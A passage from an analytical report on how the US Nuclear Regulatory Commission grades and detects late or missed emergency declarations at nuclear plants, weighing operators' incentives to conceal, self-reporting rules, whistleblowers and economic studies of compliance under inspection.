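The previous test relied on general questions and a long list of examples. NRC staff thought it was too subjective, because inspectors could treat similar problems differently. The number of Green findings had varied widely between the agency's regions, with the largest gap in 2013. Training in 2015 reduced the differences, but staff worried that its effect would fade as inspectors left. The new test is part of the grading guidance for each area, so inspectors can screen and grade a problem at the same time.

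The staff also compared the NRC with five other federal agencies, including the Federal Aviation Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency, and concluded that those agencies focus formal enforcement on serious, wilful or repeated violations. The staff's options ranged from leaving the test unchanged to abolishing Green findings.

A more consistent test is an advantage, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could have made the test clearer without raising the threshold. The NRC expects the higher threshold to lead to fewer findings of very low significance. Its staff acknowledged that this could reduce outside confidence in the inspections. It could also make it harder to spot a weakness common to several small problems.

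If a Shift Manager declares an Unusual Event four minutes late for no good reason, and the delay doesn't affect the response, the NRC could now treat it as a minor problem that never appears in a public report. A missed Unusual Event should be harder to dismiss as minor, because the operator didn't classify the emergency at all. Either way, a fall in Green findings after mid-2026 won't by itself mean that operators are getting better at declaring emergencies.

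In a separate decision in January 2026, the NRC's commissioners ruled that White findings identified by a plant's operator will no longer count towards the category that determines how closely the NRC oversees the plant. Inspectors will still follow up on these findings.

### The drill and exercise indicator

Real emergencies are too rare to show how well most crews would classify one, so the NRC also relies on drills and exercises. Operators run these, score their own performance and report the results as a performance indicator, which measures the share of opportunities in which staff correctly and promptly classified an emergency, notified the authorities or recommended protective measures.

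An operator needs at least 90% to stay in the Green band, and a lower score brings more NRC oversight. The NRC reasons that drills are supposed to reveal weaknesses, and that operators might stop looking for them if each one led to a penalty. It therefore doesn't normally issue a finding for a weakness that the operator identifies and corrects. But a declaration made after 19 minutes in a drill still counts as a failed opportunity, even if the NRC might have excused the same delay in a real emergency.

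Combining three skills in one score can hide a problem. Suppose an operator has 20 opportunities to classify an emergency, 20 to notify the authorities and 10 to recommend protective measures. If staff get four classifications wrong and do everything else correctly, they score 46 out of 50, or 92%. That is rated Green, although one in five classifications was wrong. The NRC warns its inspectors about this and tells them to look at each skill separately when a weakness recurs.

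#### How the NRC checks the scores

The most thorough check is at a major exercise every two years. Under the NRC's *Exercise Evaluation* (2026), inspectors spend about 80 to 85 hours on it and make their own notes on how staff perform. They keep any weaknesses they notice to themselves until the operator has finished its critique and senior managers have reviewed it. They then compare their notes with the critique and check the scores.

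The operator's critique of an exercise shows whether it can find its own mistakes without help. If the critique misses a weakness that the NRC considers a failed opportunity in one of the key skills, the finding may be White. The operator therefore has more to lose by overlooking a wrong classification than by admitting it. Inspectors also check whether the people running the exercise prompt the participants, since prompting could hide a weakness.

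In the year between these exercises, resident inspectors observe three emergency-preparedness activities, preferably drills that count towards the indicator. The whole inspection takes five to seven hours. The NRC (2026) tells inspectors to avoid activities staged for outside auditors, such as the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, because staff may not perform as they would in a real event.

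Operators also score drills that no inspector attends. The NRC used to check performance indicators under a separate inspection procedure, but NRC staff proposed dropping it because it had led to very few findings. For emergency preparedness, they moved the check into an inspection held every two years. Few past errors changed an indicator's colour, which supports dropping the procedure, but an operator that inflates its scores may now go unnoticed for longer.

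Even accurate scores measure only part of a crew's job, because staff in a drill usually know that an emergency is coming and that someone will judge how they classify it. The crew at Oyster Creek was dealing with blocked screens at three in the morning and had to recognise, without that warning, that the falling water level was also an emergency.

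## Why an operator might not declare

The crew at Oyster Creek seems to have missed its Alert by using the EAL list badly. A crew could also recognise an emergency and keep quiet about it, or put off declaring it, hoping the trouble would pass. These failures need different remedies, because a penalty can only influence a crew that knows it has a decision to make.

### Three ways a declaration fails

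In the Sunday example, a radiation reading passed the Alert threshold at 02:02 and the crew declared nothing. Suppose the log contains only a short note about a faulty monitor. The Shift Manager may have believed the reading, found the matching EAL and written a false entry to conceal the emergency. Or the Shift Manager may have believed the reading but expected a closed valve to bring it down within half an hour, and planned to declare an Alert if it didn't. The 2011 rule forbids this kind of waiting. The crew may also have mistakenly thought the monitor was broken. Picking the wrong EAL, or being too busy to open the list, is also an honest mistake.

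Penalties should work best against concealment, because someone who hides an emergency has probably considered the risk that the NRC will find out. They should also discourage delay, though less reliably. A Shift Manager who means to declare in twenty minutes may not feel that this breaks a rule, so training on when the deadline falls could reduce delay more than a bigger fine would.

A penalty can't deter a mistake that the crew doesn't know it is making, but it can influence the managers who decide how many people to put on a shift and how to train them. If the NRC punished honest mistakes severely, though, a crew that later discovered it had failed to declare an Alert would have a strong reason to conceal the mistake.

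One of the two slow declarations that the NRC warned operators about in 1985 looks like an honest failure under pressure. *Timely Declaration of an Emergency Class, Implementation of an Emergency Plan* (NRC, 1985) describes how the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost all its feedwater, which it needed to carry heat away from the reactor, for nearly 12 minutes from 1:35 a.m. on 9 June 1985. The plant's emergency plan called for a Site Area Emergency, but everyone in the control room who understood the event was busy stabilising the plant.

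At 2:11 the shift technical advisor, an engineer who supports the crew, phoned the NRC and mentioned that the feedwater pumps had stopped, but not how long the plant had gone without feedwater. The operator declared an Unusual Event at 2:25, 50 minutes after the trouble began and two classes below the one its plan called for. By then the plant no longer met the threshold for the higher class. The county heard about the emergency at 2:29. The state of Ohio heard more than six hours later, after the emergency was over, because the operator relied on the county to pass on the message and the county couldn't reach the state's representative.

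The operator was probably not playing the event down, because at 2:26 the advisor told the NRC that the plan classed a total loss of feedwater as a Site Area Emergency. The NRC blamed competing priorities, since the same supervisor had to both make the plant safe and start the emergency plan. The operator responded by moving the advisor's office close to the control room, replacing 24-hour duty with 12-hour shifts, and training the advisor to help classify events.

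The other case, at the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin, was a failure of reporting. The operator told the NRC of an Unusual Event within 12 minutes, but a security guard made the call from outside the control room and couldn't answer questions. NRC headquarters didn't learn until two and a half hours later that the plant had lost its outside power.

These cases don't show that concealment is rare. If an operator hides an emergency successfully, the NRC has no case to write about.

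### What declaring costs

The most predictable drawback of declaring is the staff time it takes, because the company activates its emergency organisation, as NEI notes. The Atomic Industrial Forum's *Comments on NUREG-0610* (1979), an industry association's response to the NRC's first draft of the emergency classes, sets out the forum's own version. In an Alert, the company would activate whichever parts of its emergency organisation the event required. In a site emergency, it would also open a technical support centre and an operations centre near the plant, send monitoring teams into the field, make senior managers available and hold regular press briefings.

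The forum wanted the NRC to abolish the Unusual Event class because it considered many of its events too minor to be emergencies. For example, if a false signal started a reactor's emergency cooling system, the draft would require the operator to alert outside agencies before it knew whether there was an accident, then call again to say there wasn't. The forum proposed a class called "in-plant occurrence", for which operators would not call outside agencies for help in protecting the public. Operators would agree with local officials on which minor events to report. The forum thought drills could test the telephone links just as well as real reports could.

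The forum's scheme would have lowered the class of some real events. In October 1979 a tube broke in a steam generator at the Prairie Island plant in Minnesota. The forum judged that this was probably a site emergency under the NRC's draft but only an Alert under the forum's scheme. The NRC kept the Unusual Event class. All this is good evidence that operators found it burdensome to declare minor events, but because the industry argued openly for different rules, it is poor evidence that operators would break the rules to avoid declaring.

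A declaration also brings publicity, and news coverage can be more alarming than the NRC's judgement. On 13 October 2026 the NRC wrote to Holtec, the company preparing to restart the Palisades plant, about workers in two departments who were reluctant to raise safety concerns. The NRC reported no violations and said it was confident that the problem would not adversely affect the restart. Nine days later, *Palisades recovers damaged nuclear fuel assembly, but critics of restart escalate concerns* (Combs, 2026) linked the NRC's warning to safety in its summary. The comparison is indirect because Holtec had not declared an emergency over the issue, but a declaration would probably attract at least as much attention.

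Even a mild rating can make the news. RTO Insider's *NRC Finds Minor Violations, Elevates Oversight of 5 Reactors* (2026) covered five reactors that the NRC had placed under closer oversight, although their violations were minor. The five stood out because the other 90 operating reactors were in the top category.

An operator might also want to avoid the inspections that can follow a declaration. The NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025) reviewed 84 findings above Green from 2015 to 2024. About 65% involved problems that became apparent on their own or that inspectors identified through reactive inspections, written event reports or yearly checks of selected problems. The figure isn't specific to declared emergencies, but it gives operators reason to expect that inspectors who follow up an event may find something serious. The operator may also have to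 pay for the visit, because the NRC bills the plant being inspected when inspectors work away from their assigned site.

There is less evidence on political and investor reactions. A plant's opponents can use its troubles against it, as critics of the Palisades restart have done. An emergency class also describes what might happen, so it can sound worse than the outcome. The forum noted that Three Mile Island would have belonged in the highest class, although in its view the accident had no real effects off the site. Investors hear about a declaration when everyone else does, but if a company's shares then fall, it is hard to tell whether the declaration or the accident caused the drop.

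Finally, a Shift Manager who declares an emergency that turns out not to exist has called colleagues out of bed and embarrassed the company. The Palisades letter shows that fear of retaliation can keep people at a nuclear plant from speaking up. But the letter concerned the supply chain and quality assurance departments, not the control room, so it doesn't show that this fear affects declarations.

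### When silence would be cheaper

Suppose an operator considered only its own costs. It would declare an emergency when

C < p × F + H

Here C is the cost of declaring, p is the chance that the NRC finds out about a missed declaration, and F is the full penalty if it does, including fines, extra inspections and damage to the company's reputation. H is the expected added harm to the operator if help comes late. The earlier comparison of inspection grades left out C and H.

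The numbers in this example of a minor event are invented. Declaring costs $400,000, and the penalty for a missed declaration is $2 million. There is a 1% chance that the event gets worse, in which case late help would add $10 million of damage to the plant. H is therefore 1% of $10 million, or $100,000.

| | 5% chance of detection | 50% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Expected penalty | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
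| Expected added harm | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Total cost of silence | $200,000 | $1,100,000 |
| Cost of declaring | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Cheaper choice | Silence | Declaring |

The two choices cost the same when the chance of detection is 15%. Below that, the operator saves money by staying silent.

If the event is serious, with a 20% chance of getting worse, H rises to $2 million, and the operator would declare even if the NRC had no chance of finding out. Self-interest and safety therefore both favor declaring in a bad accident, and penalties matter most for minor events. This may be another reason why the late and missed declarations from 2000 to 2009 were all in the two lowest classes.

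The formula leaves out harm to the neighbours. If late help in the minor event would also cause them $50 million of harm, the 1% chance of this adds $500,000 to the expected harm from silence. The total for the operator and its neighbours would then be $600,000, against a cost of $400,000 for declaring. At a 5% chance of detection, the operator would still prefer silence, so the penalty has to make up the difference.

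In the serious event, waiting can be cheaper than declaring at once, even though concealment would not be. Suppose the crew sees a 60% chance that the condition will clear within ten minutes. Waiting then saves an expected $240,000 in declaration costs. If the condition clears, the operator has a 5% chance of being caught and paying the $2 million penalty, which adds $60,000 to the expected cost of waiting. If it doesn't clear, the operator declares late and pays, say, $200,000, which adds another $80,000. Including $50,000 for the harm from a ten-minute delay, the expected cost of waiting is $190,000, still less than the $240,000 it saves. If the chance of detection were 50%, waiting would cost $730,000, and the operator would do better to declare at once.

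### Kaplow and Shavell on self-reporting

Economists have modelled a similar choice for people who break rules. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994), someone who has committed a harmful act can either report it or keep quiet. A person who reports pays a fixed sanction, r, while a person who keeps quiet faces a probability, p, that an inspection will reveal the act and lead to a larger sanction, s. Reporting is worthwhile when r is no more than p × s, the expected sanction for keeping quiet.

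If the larger sanction is $1 million and the chance of inspection is 20%, people will report when doing so costs them $200,000 or less. Setting the sanction for reporting at exactly $200,000 doesn't make the harmful act more attractive, because offenders expect to pay that much either way. The authority no longer has to inspect the people who report, and those people pay a known amount instead of risking the larger sanction. Kaplow and Shavell used this reasoning to prove that, for any enforcement scheme without self-reporting, a scheme with self-reporting can produce the same behaviour at a lower enforcement cost. The costs of handling reports and collecting payments can reduce or cancel this saving.

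They also considered why people often fail to report in practice. The discount for reporting may be too small. People may underestimate the chance of detection or the penalty, or not realise what they have done, much like a crew that misreads an EAL. Some know that detection is unlikely in their own case, as a crew might on a Sunday night with no inspector in the building and ERDS switched off.

The model doesn't fit emergency declarations well, mainly because meeting a threshold is not an offence. An operator isn't to blame when a storm cuts the plant off from the grid, and the NRC imposes no sanction for declaring the resulting Unusual Event. Declaring still burdens the operator, but much of the burden comes from journalists, politicians and the operator's own call-out of staff, so the NRC can't follow the model's recommendation to reduce it to match the chance of detection. The NRC has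 more control over the chance of detection and the penalty for not declaring.

In the model, the authority also can't make the consequences of reporting too light, or more people would commit the harmful act. This matters less for nuclear emergencies, because lighter consequences for declaring don't make storms more likely. They might slightly weaken an operator's incentive to prevent emergencies through good maintenance. False alarms are also a risk. In the model, people who have done nothing wrong never report themselves, but a crew unsure about a reading may declare an emergency that doesn't exist.

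The benefits also differ. A declaration is mainly meant to get help early, whereas Kaplow and Shavell mention only in a footnote that a prompt report, such as one about a toxic spill, can reduce the harm. Their main interest is in saving enforcement costs, and they note that self-reporting may save nothing when officers watch everyone, as traffic police do. Resident inspectors are similar, because the NRC posts at least two at every operating plant however candid the operator is.

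The model fits better when a crew discovers afterward that it failed to declare an emergency. A crew that discovers on Monday that it missed an Alert on Sunday has broken a rule and must report this to the NRC within an hour. A purely self-interested operator will stay silent if it expects the same penalty whether it reports the failure or the NRC finds it, since the NRC might not find it. A smaller penalty for self-reporting could change that, though the operator would also have to consider the publicity.

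### Rules that reward candour

The discount for self-reporting is clearest in drills. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's grading guidance, a weakness is not a deficiency if the operator identifies it in its own critique. The operator gets a deficiency for failing to identify the weakness or to correct it in time. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, the sanction for reporting is close to zero, so an operator should be better off reporting a mistake whenever the NRC has some chance of noticing it.

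Operators have less incentive to identify weaknesses in smaller drills than in full-scale exercises. According to the NRC, overlooking a weakness in a smaller drill can lead to no more than a Green finding. Inspectors are also less likely to attend these drills, so they are less likely to detect the oversight.

The protection covers mistakes by staff but not faults in the plan. If a crew declares the wrong emergency class because it followed a faulty procedure exactly, the NRC treats the procedure as a deficiency, even if the operator found the fault. This could tempt an operator to describe a bad procedure as a crew's mistake, which would leave the procedure in place for the next emergency.

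For real events, the main credit comes from the January 2026 decision on White findings that operators identify themselves. The NRC had previously reserved such credit mostly for Green findings. Its staff wanted to encourage operators to find and fix problems in safety systems before an event required them. The staff estimated that operators had identified about 20% of the White findings from 2015 to 2024, though it wasn't always clear from past inspection reports who had identified a finding.

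Under this policy, an operator that discovers its own missed Alert has more reason to report it. A resulting White finding would not count towards closer oversight, whereas it would if an NRC inspector had discovered the failure. But the policy does not cover findings more serious than White. A missed Site Area Emergency is one of the failures the NRC most needs to know about, but it would probably be a Yellow finding, which would count towards closer oversight even if the operator discovered the failure itself.

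Two other changes weaken the incentive. In the same decision, the NRC stopped moving plants into a worse category for accumulating several White findings, so a plant that already has one gains less by identifying the next one itself. The chance of detection may also fall, because the NRC is cutting its safety inspections by about 38%, as Morgan Lewis reported. Suppose an operator loses 100 units if the NRC finds a failure and 15 if the operator reports it. At a 20% chance of detection, the expected loss from staying silent is 20 units, so the operator does better by reporting. If the chance of detection also fell by 38%, to 12.4%, the operator would do better by staying silent unless the credit brought the loss from reporting below 12.4 units. Detection may not fall in proportion to inspection hours, but a large enough drop could cancel out the effect of the credit.

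Much also depends on the definition of "licensee-identified". It currently covers problems that staff find through deliberate observation or a questioning attitude and then enter in the plant's system for correcting problems. It excludes problems that become obvious on their own, for instance through a reactor shutdown or a radiation alarm. Writing for NEI, Riti (2026) argues in *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* that this definition is too narrow. When a worker's radiation meter sounds an alarm, Riti says, the operator deserves credit because it chose the meter, set the alarm and trained the worker to respond.

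This has some merit, because the credit would reward operators for installing good monitors. But it would also reward them for noticing an alarm they could hardly have missed. Riti also wants credit for problems that an operator finds in a self-assessment shortly before an NRC inspection, if it records them before the inspectors do. Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning suggests less credit here. They argue that a confession should earn little when the police already have strong evidence, and an operator that expects inspectors to look in the same place is in a similar position. Riti accepts that credit would not normally apply when a specific NRC concern had prompted the search.

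It is unclear how the definition would apply to a missed declaration. The definition lists critiques as deliberate observation, and a review after an event is a critique, but an inspector could argue that the event itself revealed the problem. So an operator can't count on the discount. The commissioners told the staff to clearly define an operator-identified White finding.

### Lying, misconduct and retaliation

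These discounts would do little if lying had few consequences. Under Section 50.9 of the federal rules, the information an operator gives the NRC and the records it must keep have to be complete and accurate in everything that matters. An operator that falsifies a required log to hide an emergency therefore breaks this rule as well as the requirement to declare.

Section 50.5 forbids deliberate misconduct by individuals, including contractors. It covers intentional omissions, so a Shift Manager who knows that the plant has met an EAL and chooses not to declare could personally face enforcement. The NRC can bar people from licensed nuclear work, which could end the career of an employee who may care little about a fine on the company. The NRC would have to prove that the person knew, so the rule doesn't apply to someone who honestly misread an instrument.

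Under Section 50.7, an operator may not fire or otherwise punish workers for raising safety concerns with their employer or the NRC. Workers who suffer retaliation normally have 180 days to seek a remedy from the Department of Labor, and the NRC can separately penalise the company.

### Workers who go to the NRC

Workers can take a concern directly to a resident inspector or another NRC office without telling their managers. This is most useful against concealment, because an emergency stays hidden only if everyone who knows about it stays silent.

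Suppose six people on a shift know that the Shift Manager hid an Alert, and each has a 5% chance of telling the NRC. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one tells the NRC is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. That is above the 15% at which declaring became the better choice for the operator in the minor event. If fear of retaliation cuts each person's chance to 1%, the combined chance falls to about 6%, and not declaring becomes better for the operator again. In practice colleagues influence one another, so the true figures could be higher or lower. Workers can't report an honest misreading, because nobody on the shift knows about it.

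The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* counts allegations from current and former employees, contractors and anonymous sources at each plant. From January 2022 to September 2026, the 56 entries in its main list totaled 775 allegations, or about three a year each, though the numbers vary widely between plants.

| Plant | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
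| Palisades | 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 12 |
| Saint Lucie | 5 | 4 | 21 | 3 | 2 |
| Vogtle, new reactors | 29 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Columbia | 11 | 13 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Millstone | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The counts don't give the subject of each allegation, so they can't show how often workers report missed declarations. A high number may mean that a plant has many problems, that its workers trust the NRC, or that they distrust their managers. It may also reflect a large workforce. The new Vogtle reactors in Georgia had 29 allegations in 2022, when they were still under construction. A low number is also hard to interpret, because both frightened and contented workers may stay quiet.

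Palisades had the most allegations of any plant in the first nine months of 2026, and no other plant had more than seven. In July, the NRC began a special inspection there after routine inspections and other sources pointed to possible trouble. Most staff felt free to raise safety concerns, but inspectors found a "chilled work environment" in the supply chain and quality assurance departments, meaning that people there were reluctant to report problems. Quality assurance staff check other people's work, so mistakes anywhere in the plant could go unnoticed if they don't speak up.

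The plant's managers had earlier warning signs from their own system for handling problems and their employee concerns programme, but their response hadn't worked. Workers may have gone to the NRC because they had lost faith in these channels. The number of allegations can't confirm this, and a plant preparing to restart may also have more people on site to make them.

In its October letter, the NRC asked Holtec to tell its workforce about the problem, have an independent organisation evaluate it, and send a plan for the evaluation within 30 days. The NRC had found no violation, so it imposed no penalty. Workers can therefore be afraid to speak up even at a plant that is complying with the rules.

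The NRC also looks for this problem in its routine inspections. Its procedure on how operators find and fix problems is partly meant to confirm that workers feel free to raise safety concerns. Since the 2026 cuts, however, the team inspection in that procedure concentrates on the operator's system for correcting problems, and the other areas it used to cover have become optional yearly checks. Some plants may therefore go years without inspectors routinely checking whether workers are afraid to speak up.

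## What the evidence says about self-reporting under inspection

The formula in the previous section implies that an operator that cares only about its own costs will be honest about a minor event if it expects the NRC to find out anyway. Economists have tested versions of this idea on nuclear plants, polluting factories and importers. Firms generally report more honestly when somebody checks them, though in a Norwegian experiment a letter announcing more checks had no visible effect. None of this research covered emergency declarations, so the results apply here only by analogy.

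### Estimating what NRC inspectors missed

Violations that nobody finds do not appear in inspection records. Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, addressed this problem with a statistical model and data from more than a thousand NRC inspections. The model allowed for violations that inspectors missed or that lasted from one inspection to the next. Feinstein used it to study how detection rates varied among inspectors, which plants were most prone to violations, and whether undetected violations were related to abnormal events.

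Such a model can estimate the total number of violations from differences between inspectors only by making an assumption about how violations arise and how inspectors overlook them. Suppose two inspectors visit similar plants, and one records an average of four violations per visit while the other records two. If the plants really are alike, the second inspector misses at least half of the violations. But the first may miss some too, and if that inspector catches only half, the true average is eight. Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017), in *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety*, call Feinstein's assumptions "rather arbitrary" because economic theory doesn't support them.

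Later economists also describe Feinstein's results differently. *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2012) says Feinstein found no sign that inspecting a plant improved its later compliance. Bizet and colleagues, who found that monitoring improves compliance, say their result agrees with Feinstein's. The inspections Feinstein studied predate the NRC's Reactor Oversight Process by more than a decade.

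Newer evidence suggests that it matters who does the inspecting. *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* (Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, 2024) found that US plants farther from the NRC's regional offices had more safety incidents, and their staff were less well trained for emergencies, even though every plant has resident inspectors. The distant plants tended to get less experienced inspectors. In a later version, Amore and colleagues (2025) estimated that doubling an inspector's experience raises a plant's emergency training scores by 0.3 percentage points. The effect is small, but they value it at about $1.2 billion a year in avoided revenue losses across the industry.

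### Counting events that are hard to hide

Researchers can also avoid this problem by studying events that an operator can't conceal. After US electricity markets were restructured, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at these reactors with the change at reactors that kept their old owners.

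Using several safety measures, Hausman found that safety improved at reactors after they were sold, and that they also generated more electricity. The whole industry was improving, so only improvement beyond that of the other reactors would count as an effect of the sale. For example, if sudden shutdowns fell from 1.0 to 0.5 a year at the sold reactors and from 1.0 to 0.7 at the others (these figures are invented), the effect would be the extra drop of 0.2.

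A profit-seeking owner might also report fewer problems, making a plant look safer than it was. Hausman's measures included automatic reactor shutdowns, which largely avoid this difficulty. Bizet and colleagues point out that a shutdown changes how much electricity the plant produces, so the operator is certain to notice it and has to report it.

The result is disputed. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered problems in the data and methods of this research and found a much smaller effect. It was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009, or when they used only data from before 2008. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to the issues they raised. Both analyses are evidence against the fear that the sales would make plants much less safe, but the evidence that the sales made them safer is weaker. Neither analysis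 measures how honestly the owners reported, because both use a safety measure that nobody can falsify.

Bizet and colleagues tried to answer this question for France by comparing events that are easy to hide with events that aren't. One company, EDF, owned all 58 French reactors, but managers at each of the 19 sites decided which events to report to the safety authority. Since 2006, French law has required every plant to have a local commission of elected officials, environmental groups, union members and other citizens. The commissions question the plant's managers, invite the press to meetings and, if they can afford it, hire independent experts, but they can't punish the plant. Their yearly budgets ranged from €5,000 to more than €190,000.

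Simply comparing budgets could mislead, because a troubled plant might attract a better-funded commission. The researchers therefore used errors in local governments' revenue forecasts. When tax income is higher than expected, a commission may get more money for reasons unrelated to the plant. For 2008 to 2015, they found that extra funding did not significantly increase how carefully managers treated safety, judging by automatic shutdowns and reactor reliability. Reports of significant events did increase, so they concluded that managers were hiding or overlooking fewer of them. An extra €2,000 in a commission's budget raised compliance with the reporting rules by about 1%.

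*The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance*, a later version by Bizet, Bonev and Leveque with records going back to 1978, again found better reporting and little or no direct effect on safety. They never observed an unreported event directly, so their conclusion holds only if they measured safety well enough to rule out a real increase in incidents. Still, it suggests that self-reported statistics can mislead, since a plant that reports more events may simply have become more candid.

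### Two experiments with inspectors

In an experiment, firms are picked for inspection at random, so the researcher doesn't have to worry that regulators send inspectors to the worst ones. Telle helped Norway's environmental agency run one on about 2,000 importers of Asian goods, such as toys and electronics, that could contain hazardous substances. The agency visited some firms and sent others the same form its inspectors used, to fill in themselves. The experiment included 114 visits and 420 self-audits from 2008 to 2010.

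| Comparison | Share of audits that found a violation |
|---|---|
| Inspector's visit, against self-audit | 54%, against 30% |
| No audit the year before, against an audit the year before | 41%, against 26% |
| No letter announcing more audits, against a letter | 33%, against 41% (difference not statistically significant) |

The visited firms and the self-auditing firms should have had about the same share of violators. So for every 54 violators a visit would have exposed, about 24 went undetected in a self-audit. Telle calls this evasion but acknowledges that some firms may not have understood the rules. The agency had hardly enforced the rules before 2007, so ignorance is quite likely.

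An inspector's visit also cut the violation rate the next year by 28 percentage points, and a self-audit cut it by 12. The letter, which told firms that the agency would check more of them and reminded them of the penalties, had no measurable effect. Telle suggests that this is because the agency usually warns a violator first and punishes it only if it doesn't cooperate. A firm that expects a second chance can wait until somebody catches it. In the earlier formula, raising the chance of detection changes little if the penalty is close to zero.

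Telle mentions a similar result from Denmark, where Kleven and colleagues sent some taxpayers letters saying they had a 50% or 100% chance of an audit. Even these letters had a surprisingly small effect on what people reported. On the other hand, Telle cites Short and Toffel, among others, as evidence that firms consider regulators' activities a crucial source of pressure. Firms' own accounts of what influences them are weaker evidence than an experiment. The Norwegian experiment was small, though, and covered one kind of regulation. The agency didn't record how serious each violation was, so the firms may have mostly left out trivial ones.

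The other experiment dealt with auditors who depend on the firms they audit. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. An auditor who reports bad news may lose the customer. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative over two years on 473 plants. Half of them, picked at random, came under new rules:

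- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if these repeat measurements showed that their reports were accurate.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they were presumably less likely to attract attention than very low ones. Plants typically paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors had probably made up their numbers. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully at the plants under the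 new ones, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people.

The plants responded by polluting less, especially the dirtiest ones, which faced the harshest penalties. The researchers introduced all four changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed, although some non-experimental evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped. The old system was so weak that regulators, auditors and plants all agreed beforehand that its reports were unreliable. A regulator starting from a better system should therefore expect a smaller gain.

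The NRC's inspectors already resemble the reformed auditors in one important way: an operator can't choose or dismiss them. A Shift Manager works for the operator, and so is more like an auditor under the old rules.

### What carries over to a decision made in 15 minutes

The auditors in Gujarat had weeks to decide what to write, and the Norwegian importers could fill in their forms at a desk. A Shift Manager has 15 minutes to decide whether to declare an emergency, while also controlling the plant. The evidence on deliberate misreporting therefore applies more to what the company does afterwards, when it scores a drill, reviews an event or works out the next day whether a reading called for an Alert. Managers take part in those decisions, and the company has time to consider its interests.

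The gap that Telle found between visits and self-audits may apply better to the control room, because it includes failures to report that come from honest ignorance. An importer that doesn't understand a rule and a crew that misreads its EAL list will both fail to report, and an outside inspector can correct either. Telle's results also suggest that the correction lasts at least a year, which is an argument for having inspectors watch drills even if they rarely find anything serious.

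Repeating the measurements would be harder at a nuclear plant. In Gujarat the independent agency could return a couple of weeks later and still learn something about a factory's pollution, but a high radiation reading may be gone in an hour, so the NRC would have to look at recorded data. Checking hours at random wouldn't be enough, because 94 reactors accumulate about 820,000 hours a year. If operators missed ten emergencies a year and each lasted an hour, a random check of 1% of those hours would find one about every ten years. Software that compared all the stored readings with each plant's EALs would be much more likely to find them, at least for thresholds that depend on an instrument.

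Such a search would also help show how many emergencies US operators never declared, which is the largest gap in the evidence. None of these studies estimates that number, and the NRC's 13 cases are only the ones it found, so the best available evidence about declarations is indirect.

### The performance figures behind the 2026 cuts

When the NRC's staff proposed cutting inspection hours by 38%, they argued mainly that plants have become much safer since the Reactor Oversight Process began in 2000 and so need less checking. The NRC paper compares several counts, including reactor trips, or scrams (sudden shutdowns), and accident precursors (events, or periods with faulty equipment, that brought a plant closer to core damage).

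| What the NRC counted | Change | Could a problem escape the count? |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor trips | About half as many a year since 2020 as in the first five years | Hardly ever, because the plant stops producing electricity |
| Accident precursors | Down about 60% over 25 years | Sometimes: a trip or a loss of grid power is obvious, but someone has to discover that standby equipment doesn't work |
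| Findings above Green | About 70% fewer a year since 2015 than in 2000–2014 | Yes, if nobody finds the problem or the NRC grades it lower |
| Performance indicators above Green | 86% fewer a year over the same periods | Yes, because operators calculate the figures themselves |
| Green findings on problems that revealed themselves | Down 25% to 50% over 20 years | Less easily, because the problem affected equipment or operations |
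| Green findings that NRC inspectors identified | A steep fall from 2015 to 2020, then a rise | Yes, because inspectors have to look |

Thirteen reactors closed over this period and four started or restarted, but the staff got essentially the same results when they calculated the figures per reactor.

Trips are the best evidence that plants actually improved, because an operator can't hide them by not reporting them. The staff acknowledge that trips have risen slightly in recent years, but they remain far below the level of the early 2000s. The precursor count is also fairly convincing, because the NRC has kept the criteria for it much the same since 2000.

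The drop in serious findings is harder to interpret. The staff attribute part of it to a change in how the NRC grades security problems, and much of it to plant modifications that made equipment failures less dangerous. Only the modifications made plants safer. Suppose the underlying problems had halved, as trips did. A 70% drop in findings would then mean that the NRC was recording 60% as many serious findings per problem as before. That could be because the problems were milder, the grading was more lenient or inspectors noticed fewer of them.

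The NRC's figures for Green findings show how much a count can depend on inspectors. The total was lowest in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and rose again as inspections recovered. Findings that inspectors had to identify rose more than findings about problems that became apparent on their own. The dip was therefore probably due to the disruption rather than a brief, large improvement in plant safety. Changes in training and guidance had also reduced the count since 2015, so the staff gave Green findings less weight than the other counts in their overall case.

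#### What the trends say about inspecting less

Even if every count were accurate, the record wouldn't show how plants perform over a long period with 38% less inspection, because it contains no such period. Results improved while the baseline inspection programme shrank by only 7%, from about 2,165 hours a year per site in 2000 to 2,012 before the cuts. The staff credit the improvement to plant modifications, better maintenance, extra safety equipment and the removal of weak points whose failure could cause serious trouble. Inspections may also have contributed, but the record doesn't show how much each cause mattered. The staff say they can't calculate from these trends how many hours of inspection are enough.

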